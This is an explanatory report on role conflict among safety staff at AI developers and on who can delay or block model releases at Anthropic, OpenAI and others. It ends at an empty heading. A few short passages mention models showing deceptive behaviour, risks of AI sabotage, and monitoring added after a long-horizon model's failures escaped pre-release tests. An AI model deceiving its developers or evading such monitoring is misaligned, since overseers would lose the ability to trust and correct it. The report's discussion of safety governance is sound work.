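# Role conflict and the staffing of safety teams at AI developers

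## What role conflict is and why safety staff face it

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models and release them to the public or for wide use among their own employees. The large ones employ safety staff, who study the harms a model could cause, test for them or reduce them. These employees face conflicting demands. A tester who finds that a model could help someone build a weapon has a reason to ask for more time, but her employer has a launch date, and the manager who asked for the test may also be responsible for the launch.

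Role conflict occurs when a job carries expectations that a person cannot all meet, because meeting one makes another harder to meet. Psychologists and sociologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly among managers, nurses, salespeople and other employees outside AI. It matters at AI developers because the decision to release a model rests partly on what safety staff report. People who work on the problem disagree about where to put these staff. Some would keep them inside the research teams that build the model, some want a separate function with power to block a release, and others would rather rely on checks from outside the company. These arrangements affect different kinds of role conflict, so the kinds need to be distinguished first.

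### A role as a set of expectations

The standard account comes from Robert Kahn and colleagues, in *Organizational Stress* (1964). In their theory, every employee has people who depend on how the employee does the job: a manager, colleagues, subordinates, customers, and sometimes outsiders. Each of them has expectations and communicates them through instructions, praise, or silence when a certain topic comes up in a meeting. Kahn and colleagues called these people role senders, and the role is the set of expectations they send. The employee perceives those expectations, perhaps wrongly, and acts. The senders observe the response, then press harder or ease off.

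On this view, a job description covers only part of a job. A formal mandate is the set of duties and powers written in a policy, contract, job description or law. Informal expectations are what colleagues and managers reward or punish in practice. A tester's contract may require her to report every serious finding while promotions go to people who keep launches on schedule. Her role then includes both the duty to report and the expectation that she keep launches on schedule.

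Kahn and colleagues distinguished four kinds of role conflict. In intrasender conflict, one person makes incompatible demands, as when a manager tells a security engineer to lock down access to a model and also to let every researcher in by the afternoon. In intersender conflict, several people want different things. For example, a product manager asks for a filter that refuses fewer requests, while the legal department asks for one that refuses more. Interrole conflict can arise when one person holds two roles, such as an alignment researcher who helped train a model and then sits on the panel that reviews it. Person-role conflict is between the job and the employee's own values, as when a policy analyst must publicly defend a position she thinks is reckless.

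Role overload is slightly different because the demands are compatible in principle. Each may be reasonable, but the employee lacks the time or resources to meet them all.

People's answers to questionnaires do not fall as neatly into the four kinds. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* started with those kinds and 224 candidate questions, which expert raters cut to 96. A pilot with 65 people left 43 questions and only three interpretable dimensions. Person-role conflict has also received little attention of its own, a criticism that *Person/Role Conflict* (1981) made of the research of its day. This gap matters for the study of AI developers, where some people take safety jobs because they hold strong views about the risks.

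### Three things that resemble it

Role ambiguity is a lack of clear information about what a job requires or what authority it carries. A safety employee faces role ambiguity if she does not know whether her report can stop a launch. She faces role conflict if she knows it can but her manager has told her not to let that happen. More information helps with ambiguity but may only make the conflict clearer.

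A financial conflict of interest doesn't require a role sender. An employee whose shares gain value when a model ships has a private reason to judge it safe, even if all her managers have asked her to be strict. An employee with no shares can still receive contradictory demands. The usual remedies for a conflict of interest are to disclose it, sell the asset or hand the decision to someone else, but these don't resolve contradictory instructions.

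Ordinary disagreement is the easiest of the three to confuse with role conflict, since both involve people who want different things. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) give disputes over resources, procedures and the interpretation of facts as examples of what researchers call task conflict. Two testers who interpret the same result differently are having such a dispute, and their disagreement may improve the test. It becomes role conflict if one tester controls the other's promotion and expects agreement, or if a third person has to act on both interpretations at once.

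### How researchers measure it, and what they found

Most of the evidence rests on one questionnaire, which Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) developed and tested on managers. According to QIC-WD (2022), a US centre that studies the child-welfare workforce, it has 14 statements, eight about conflict and six about ambiguity. Respondents mark how well each statement fits their job. The conflict statements include getting incompatible requests from two or more people, and doing things that one person will accept and another will not. The ambiguity statements describe clarity, so agreeing with them indicates less ambiguity. Examples include knowing what one's responsibilities are and, in the version that McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise* adapts for students, being sure how the company will judge one for a raise.

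The conflict statements sound unpleasant and the ambiguity statements sound reassuring, and critics found that respondents reacted to this difference in tone more clearly than to the difference in topic. Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues (2008) recount the dispute in *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance*. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* also tested the scales, on 540 people in five samples, and found that the wish to look good affected the ambiguity answers but not the conflict answers. Newer questionnaires try to fix the wording problem. The Occupational Health Psychology Lab's *Role Stressor Scales*, for instance, use six statements for each concept and reverse the wording of half of them.

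A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. The best-known one on this subject, *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity and Role Conflict* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985), draws on 96 articles. *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited* (Tubre and Collins, 2000) re-examines job performance with a larger dataset. Gilboa and colleagues then pooled 169 samples, some from unpublished dissertations, with 35,265 employees in total. The figures below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The researchers corrected them for unreliable measurement, which makes them larger than the raw figures.

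| Outcome | Meta-analysis | Role ambiguity | Role conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General job satisfaction | Jackson and Schuler | −0.46 | −0.48 |
| Tension or anxiety | Jackson and Schuler | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Commitment to the organisation | Jackson and Schuler | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Inclination to leave | Jackson and Schuler | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Performance, rated by others | Jackson and Schuler | −0.12 | −0.11 |
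| Performance, objective measures | Jackson and Schuler | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Performance, self-rated | Jackson and Schuler | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Job performance | Tubre and Collins | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Job performance, all measures combined | Gilboa and colleagues | −0.24 | −0.10 |

(In their discussion Jackson and Schuler swap the two figures for tension; the ones here follow their tabulated results.)

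Role conflict and role ambiguity both go with unhappy employees, to about the same degree. The relationship with the boss looks especially poor. Jackson and Schuler found that satisfaction with supervision correlates at −0.53 with both conflict and ambiguity, and that neither correlation varied between samples by more than statistical error would produce. Örtqvist and Wincent (2006), in *Prominent consequences of role stress*, also found that conflict, ambiguity and overload go with lower commitment, but they used only 10 studies and apparently did not correct for measurement error, as Morrissette and Kisamore (2020) point out in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between role stress and organizational commitment*. In Morrissette and Kisamore's own pool of 105 studies, employees under role stress were less likely to want to stay with their employer, but their sense of needing to stay, because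 they would lose too much by leaving, showed no significant link with any of the three stressors.

Job performance correlates more strongly with role ambiguity than with role conflict. Squaring the correlations reported by Gilboa and colleagues shows that ambiguity is associated with about 6% of the variation in performance and conflict with about 1%. They argue that this is because people caught between conflicting demands can bargain over priorities and deadlines, whereas people who do not know what is expected of them have little to bargain about. These figures are averages, and Gilboa and colleagues estimate that in most settings the correlation for conflict would fall between −0.28 and 0.08, so it is noticeable in some workplaces and absent in others.

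Gargi Sawhney and colleagues found similar results in a much larger synthesis, published in 2026, which covers 515 studies and nearly 788,000 people. According to *Not all workplace stress is created equal*, an article in the management newsletter Perspectives on Leadership, ambiguity accounts for more than 80% of the explained variance in task performance, while conflict is the strongest driver of burnout and intentions to quit. The 80% is a share of the variance that the stressors explain together, which may be small. *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*, an article in the trade magazine HCAMag, gives the figure as 80.7% of "the decline in task performance", which is a far bigger claim.

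None of this establishes that role conflict or ambiguity causes the outcomes. Nearly all the studies survey employees once about both their job and their feelings, and someone in a bad mood may rate both worse. Some of the correlation also comes from similar questions. One popular index of job tension includes an item about worrying that one can't satisfy the conflicting demands of various superiors, and Jackson and Schuler observe that most of the index's items closely parallel the statements on the conflict and ambiguity scales. A third factor, such as a chaotic reorganisation, could also cause both the conflict and the unhappiness.

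Causation can also run the other way. Jackson and Schuler describe an experiment in which Barry Staw (1975) manipulated what people heard about their own performance. Those who believed they had done badly were more likely to call the situation ambiguous. *Extending the stressor-strain perspective* (Örtqvist and Wincent, 2010) reviews the possibility of reversed causality. However, three studies that questioned the same employees twice supported the view that role conflict and ambiguity come before dissatisfaction. In a field experiment, Jackson gave hospital nursing staff more say in decisions, and six months later participation was associated with lower conflict and ambiguity. These studies provide little evidence for a literature of some two hundred papers.

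The performance figures are also hard to apply to safety staff. The objective measures in these studies included sales volume, profits and number of publications, and many of the other measures were supervisors' ratings. A tester who gives in to pressure and signs a weak report on time may get an excellent rating from a supervisor who wanted the launch. Hardly anyone measured whether conflict spoils a safety check, so the small correlation between conflict and performance gives little reassurance that it doesn't.

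Jackson and Schuler's findings on formalization, the extent to which written rules govern the work, bear fairly directly on AI developers. More written rules went with much less ambiguity (−0.49) but hardly any less conflict (−0.11), though results varied widely between studies. They report that formal rules tended to increase conflict among employees with strong professional norms, because the profession and the company encouraged different behaviour. Longer-serving employees reported slightly less ambiguity but the same amount of conflict. Many AI developers now publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that states what the company tests for and how it will respond to the results. This older research suggests that such a document should make it clearer what safety staff have to do, but is unlikely to remove role conflict by itself.

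### The safety jobs and the steps to a release

Safety work at an AI developer falls roughly into five kinds of job, and one person may do more than one of them. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and look for training methods that prevent this. Dangerous-capability testers check whether a model could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, for example. Safeguards staff build the filters, refusals and monitoring meant to stop malicious users from misusing a capable model. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft and tampering. Policy staff write the safety framework, track the law and the company's promises, and deal with governments and outside testers.

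Each of these jobs can slow a release at a different point. The steps below are in their typical order, though developers run several at once and often repeat them.

| Step | What happens | How safety staff can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | The developer trains a base model on a very large body of data | Security staff ask for stronger protection before valuable weights exist |
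| Further training | Researchers train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests | Alignment researchers find deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour and ask for retraining |
| Wide internal use | Employees start to rely on the model, often as an agent that acts on company systems | Alignment and security staff ask for monitoring or limits on access first |
| Capability testing | Testers compare results with the capability thresholds in the safety framework | Testers report a crossed threshold, or ask for more time or a newer version |
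| Safeguards testing | Engineers and hired attackers try to break the protections | Safeguards staff report that attacks still succeed |
| Outside testing and publication | External groups try the model, and the company writes up the results | Policy staff hold out for longer access or a fuller account |
| Release decision | Senior managers weigh the reports | Any of the five groups can object, with whatever authority it has |
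| After release | The company watches for misuse and failures | Safeguards or security staff ask to restrict or withdraw the model |

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in the safety framework, at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Testers can properly judge whether a model has reached it only by testing a version close to the one that will ship, so their results arrive late, when the company may already have told customers a date. An alignment researcher who finds a fault in the second month may force an expensive retraining run, but the schedule can still change at that stage. This difference in timing may make testing the most exposed of the five jobs to role conflict, though that is an inference from the order of the work.

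The phrase "can cause delay" covers two very different positions. Some staff have blocking power, which is the authority to stop or delay a release unless someone more senior openly overrules them. Others have an advisory role, which gives them a right to be heard before the decision, but they can only try to persuade whoever makes it.

### A week before launch: an invented example

In an invented example, a testing lead at an AI company has seven days until a model goes public. Her team of four has checked whether it gives useful help with biological weapons, and it scores just under the capability threshold on the automated tests. Two biologists who tried the model by hand got further than those scores suggest. On Friday the training team delivered a new version, so most of her results are for a model the company no longer plans to release.

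The research head is her manager and sets her pay. He tells her to run the most demanding tests her team knows, which take three weeks, and to sign the report by Thursday. This is intrasender conflict, because both of the incompatible demands come from the same person. Of the conflicts she faces, it is the one she is most likely to settle in a single conversation, by asking him which of the two he wants.

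The product head wants the launch to go ahead on the date customers have heard. Under the safety framework, the tests must cover the version that ships. In Kahn's terms, the executives who approved the framework are the senders of that requirement, and the clash between their demand and the product head's is intersender conflict. The pressure is uneven, because the product head phones her twice a day, while the executives approved the framework a year ago and have not mentioned it since. If the product head was among those who approved it, his own demands contradict each other, and the conflict becomes intrasender.

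Outside testers have asked for ten days with the new version and for her team's raw results. The product head offers three days and wants the results kept inside the company. This too is intersender conflict, but it crosses the company's boundary, and she is the only person who hears both sides in full. Jackson and Schuler give work across such boundaries as an example of a job with high role conflict.

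She also keeps her department's launch checklist, a small extra duty. She does well at that duty when every item closes on time, but as testing lead she may have to leave one open. This is interrole conflict, and handing the checklist to a colleague would end it.

On Wednesday, the research head suggests that her report say the model remains below the threshold. This is true of the automated scores, but she thinks the biologists' results point the other way and that the sentence would mislead readers. This is person-role conflict, a conflict between her own judgement and her job. She would face it even if every manager in the company agreed that she should write that sentence.

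She has other problems that week besides role conflict. She is overloaded, because repeating the essential tests on the new version would take her team twelve working days and she has five. Her role is ambiguous, because nobody has ever told her whether the launch can proceed without her signature. She also has a financial conflict of interest, since she owns shares that will probably rise if the launch goes well. One of her testers argues with her that the biologists were simply lucky, but this is ordinary disagreement and probably useful.

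More staff would relieve the overload, and with a clearer framework she would know what effect her signature has. Neither would settle whether the product head's date or the executives' written rule prevails. To settle that, she needs either someone with authority over both sides who is willing to use it openly, or the authority to hold the launch herself.

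## Who can delay or block a release at the main AI developers

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the staff who test a model advise on its release, and the chief executive makes or shares the final decision. A few people outside management can also stop a release. In one situation, Anthropic needs the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, to release a model. A committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can halt any release, but releases don't need its approval.

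Most of these formal mandates come from policies that the companies wrote and can change. The OpenAI committee's power has a firmer basis because it also appears in an agreement with California's attorney general.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company's policy page still listed this version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The procedure centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the risks of Anthropic's models, the safeguards in place, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

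Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues comment on it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The report and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. The board and the Trust receive the report, the decisions and the internal comments after Amodei and the officer have approved the report.

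The testing lead in the invented example did not know whether a launch could proceed without her signature. Under Anthropic's procedure, she would know that it can, because only the chief executive and the officer must approve it. Her role would be advisory, with her assessment informing their decision.

The procedure applies to reports, however, and Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every model. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, so employees may be using the model before the analysis appears. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether the decision still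 looks reasonable. Some review happens earlier, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on review before internal deployment. In another section, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment risk.

Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if an argument about what the company calls marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead with a release. In this argument, the company concedes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but says that releasing one more adds little because competitors' models pose the same risk anyway. The Trust, which is outside the management line, can then block the release by withholding its approval.

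This power is narrower than it looks, because the policy has no rule on who judges whether the argument plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer judge this themselves, they can influence whether they need anyone's consent. For example, they could justify the same release instead by arguing that the safeguards are good enough, and the ordinary procedure would apply. This is a weakness in the policy's design, though there is no evidence that they have used it.

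Anthropic also promises to delay development and release in two situations. One is when it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all the competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. The first version of the policy contained a much broader commitment to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The current promises bind the company as a whole, and no member of the safety staff has a stated right to invoke them.

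The policy does leave Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, and it has done so. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As chief executive, Amodei can stop a release, but it is less clear who else could have stopped one if he had wanted to go ahead.

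### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer is the person most likely to be able to delay or block a release. Under the policy, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, ensures that the safety work has enough resources, receives reports of possible breaches, and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Trust.

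The natural reading of "the CEO and RSO" is that both must agree, so either can block a release. However, the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and no rules on who appoints the officer, sets the officer's pay or can dismiss the officer. The officer is a member of staff, and if the chief executive can replace the officer at will, the chief executive can use that power to overcome a refusal to approve a model.

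Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. Both men held the post alongside a senior technical job. The policy does not name the current officer, so it does not show whether Kaplan still holds the post in late 2026.

A chief science officer who is also Responsible Scaling Officer wants the company's research to produce better models but has to be ready to hold back a model that the research produced. This is interrole conflict in Robert Kahn's sense, and it can arise even if nobody pressures him. The arrangement has advantages, because he understands the models well and a co-founder can refuse a launch at less personal risk than a tester four levels down. But he will sometimes be judging work he helped to direct, and an observer cannot easily tell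 which role guided his decision.

Giving the two posts to different people would end the interrole conflict. The demands of the posts would still be incompatible, but the dispute would then be between two executives, and the chief executive would probably have to settle it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, four of the seven according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public in November, describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested. The Trust has places for five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn,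 2026).

Replacing directors is a slow way to influence a launch that is a week away. The board itself could act faster, and it has a safety and risk committee. In October its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. Both held seats that the Trust fills, going by the list of directors in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which was compiled before the share sale. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee or give it any part in release decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no "explicit mandate" in the prospectus for the board to have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The marginal-risk rule in the safety framework does give the board that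 say in one type of case.

Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of external reviewers. The company must also brief the Trust regularly, which had not been a formal requirement (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes). Under version 3.4, a review requested by the Trust may be public or private and may cover all or part of the report.

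The power to approve reviewers is useful because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. The policy also bars a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers from having close personal relationships with anyone who works there. But a reviewer cannot stop a release. Anthropic sends out the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

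Even without a request from the Trust, Anthropic must get an external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the omissions are serious enough to require a review. A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it, for example, if AI capabilities advance at twice their earlier rate, or the company expects them to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

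In November 2026 it became unclear whether this condition applied. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic published a day apart. In an amended filing for investors, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the duty to get an external review depends on the model, so Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold without triggering the review. The Trust could close this gap by requesting a review.

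It is harder to establish how secure the Trust is. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Earlier that month, loops had found no such route in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Anthropic was changing its share structure for the stock-market listing, and the two were describing different stages of that change. Frazier also asks whether the Trust is independent, because the founders helped choose the first trustees.

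### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

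OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In a separate May 2026 document on legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) left the framework in place and called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

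OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees the company's Preparedness Framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI describes it as a cross-functional group of company leaders, so its members presumably come from different parts of the business and hold other jobs. This gives the group seniority and a wide view of the company, but a member may have to assess a launch that their own department is waiting for. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI's leadership appointed the members and the chair.

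Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The group's role is advisory, and Stokel-Walker describes it as assessing risks and recommending safeguards. The staff who supply the group with test results are a step further from the decision, and who they are is now disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

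The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. It can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay releases. In October 2025, when the company restructured, it confirmed and extended the committee's authority in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. OpenAI therefore could not remove the power just by revising its safety framework.

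OpenAI's committee can intervene in any release, which is the broadest blocking power that anyone outside management holds at either company. Anthropic's Trust can withhold consent only when the company relies on marginal risk. But the Trust's position is stronger in another respect, because when its consent is necessary, nothing can go ahead until it acts. OpenAI's committee has to step in before a launch, so it needs to hear about a problem in time, and much of its information probably comes from the managers whose decision it would overturn.

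It is also not fully independent. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced the overlap in two cases. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

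OpenAI and Anthropic have also recently brought in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. These arrangements let more people assess the models but do not by themselves give the evaluators authority over a release.

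### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

For the mandates at the other developers, this section relies on documents from 2025, which the companies may since have replaced. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a capability threshold only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework listed several possible bodies, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

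A council whose approval is required can block a release. But these councils are made up of Google employees, so the power stays within Google's management. The phrase "appropriate corporate governance body" also doesn't specify which council decides in a given case, and a tester who wants to object needs to know which one does.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, gave the release decision to a leadership team. The research or product teams reviewed the risk that remained after safeguards, joined as needed by a multidisciplinary group of reviewers. The leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The reviewers advised this team, and some of them worked in the teams that wanted the release.

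xAI, now part of SpaceX, relied more on numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. One criterion for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted requests in its tests. The company also planned to appoint "risk owners", employees responsible for areas such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A numerical criterion can protect a tester from pressure because nobody has to ask her opinion, but it does not help when she thinks the test is poor. A risk owner may be responsible for reducing a risk without having the authority to stop a launch.

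In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones, and a developer should suspend deployment or development if a risk falls in the red zone. The laboratory and Concordia wrote it as guidance for developers in general, so it does not establish who at the laboratory would order a suspension.

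### The arrangements compared

The table lists the formal mandates. "Not specified" means the framework assigns the power to no one in particular, although someone in the company no doubt exercises it.

| Developer | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints and removes the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts, with outside reviewers in some cases | The experts, through the draft Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The board, through its general authority over the chief executive; no special procedure | Not specified for the experts or the officer; the Trust approves outside reviewers |
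| OpenAI (April 2025, with the October 2025 memorandum) | Safety staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Company leadership appointed the group under the 2023 version |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal teams, which prepare the safety case | Not specified | A corporate governance body, such as an internal safety council | Not specified | Not specified |
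| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | The same teams and reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI (August 2025) | Internal testers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The last column is the most relevant to role conflict, but it contains the least information because the companies have published very little about who controls an assessor's pay, promotion and dismissal. An assessor's independence depends on who has that control. Anthropic's policy sets detailed rules on the financial and personal ties of outside reviewers, but it has no comparable rules for the employees who write the assessment, some of whom may own shares in the company.

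### What the documents leave out

Anthropic's officer must ensure that the policy has "sufficient resources", but the policy does not specify a budget, a number of staff or an amount of computing power. The policy's first version set the computing power that testers should use to draw out a model's full abilities at 1% of the total, and required new tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with general requirements and lengthened the interval to six months.

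Anthropic had practical reasons for relaxing the rule. According to the company, one round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It also found that the three-month interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. In the terms of role theory, the old rule had caused role overload, and relaxing it may well have improved the tests. But a tester can point to a fixed number when a product manager wants quick results, whereas she has to negotiate what counts as "sufficient".

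Anthropic's policy also sets time limits for publishing reports and for outside reviewers to comment, but no minimum period between the delivery of a final model and its release. In the invented example, the testing lead received a new version on Friday and had to sign by the next Thursday. The policy would not entitle her to more time.

Assessors who disagree also get little help from Anthropic's policy. Internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the chief executive and the officer, and then to the board and the Trust, so it can reach people outside management. But in the ordinary procedure the board and the Trust see it only after the decision, and testers have no stated right to delay a launch until they have read it. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object if they think the public version withholds too much. Staff can also report breaches of the policy through protected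 channels, but a tester who thinks the chief executive has weighed the evidence badly may have no breach to report, because the policy makes that judgment his responsibility. The third-party review that Anthropic commissions about once a year would not settle the tester's objection either, since it checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not assess the substance of its decisions.

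## The case for placing safety staff inside research teams

The testing lead in the invented example reports to the head of research, but she starts work only when the training team has nearly finished. By then she can only accept the model or ask for a delay, which leads to an argument about the launch date. Embedded safety staff work in the research or product teams that build a model, and report through those teams. Supporters of this arrangement would have had her start months earlier. If she had seen the dangerous ability emerge during training, she could have asked for different training data while the schedule still allowed for changes.

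### What safety staff gain from working inside

The most practical argument for embedding safety staff is that they can spot problems early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. This use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. A tester who first used the model in the final round of tests would probably have missed the same failures.

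Embedded staff should also know the system better. The researchers who train a model know what data went into it, which shortcuts they took and which version behaved oddly, and much of this never reaches a written report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) is mostly critical of OpenAI, but it grants that central risk teams have a known weakness, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Warnings sent to these teams may "go to be filed rather than acted on".

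Placing safety staff inside research teams may also make colleagues more willing to listen to them and confide in them. Researchers will listen to a safety colleague who helped rescue a training run a few months earlier. They may not listen to a reviewer who arrives in the last week with a list of objections, and they have little reason to tell her their private doubts about their own model. In Robert Kahn's terms, colleagues who expect help send different signals from colleagues who expect a refusal. This argument is plausible, but it rests more on ordinary experience of offices than on measurements at AI developers.

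All these benefits come from working alongside researchers, and none of them obviously requires safety staff to report to a research manager who sets their pay. Supporters of that reporting line can also argue that a manager responsible for both research and safety can move people and computing power onto a safety problem without negotiating with another department, and can't treat safety as somebody else's job.

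### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

OpenAI gave one executive a role covering both research and safety in July 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported for WIRED that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

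The change continued a trend. Earlier in the year, Sam Altman had handed direct oversight of safety to Chen, according to a report in The Information relayed in Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. In August 2025, Chen had also moved about 14 researchers who shape how the models interact with people into the much larger group that handles further training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*.

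In his memo to staff, which Zeff saw, Chen gave speed as the reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened as a result, and that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED separately that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

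Arithmetic supports part of this argument, since three weeks of testing take up an eighth of a 24-week release cycle but half of a six-week one. If the cycle shrinks that much, the company must test while it trains, test less, or give up some of the speed. Chen's reorganisation suits testing during training. A critic would ask why he did not consider a slower cycle, since the faster pace was partly research management's choice.

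Gizmodo offers the generous interpretation that the industry is immature and the points where a model needs safety work keep changing. It found no direct evidence for the less generous interpretation, that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to ship products faster.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

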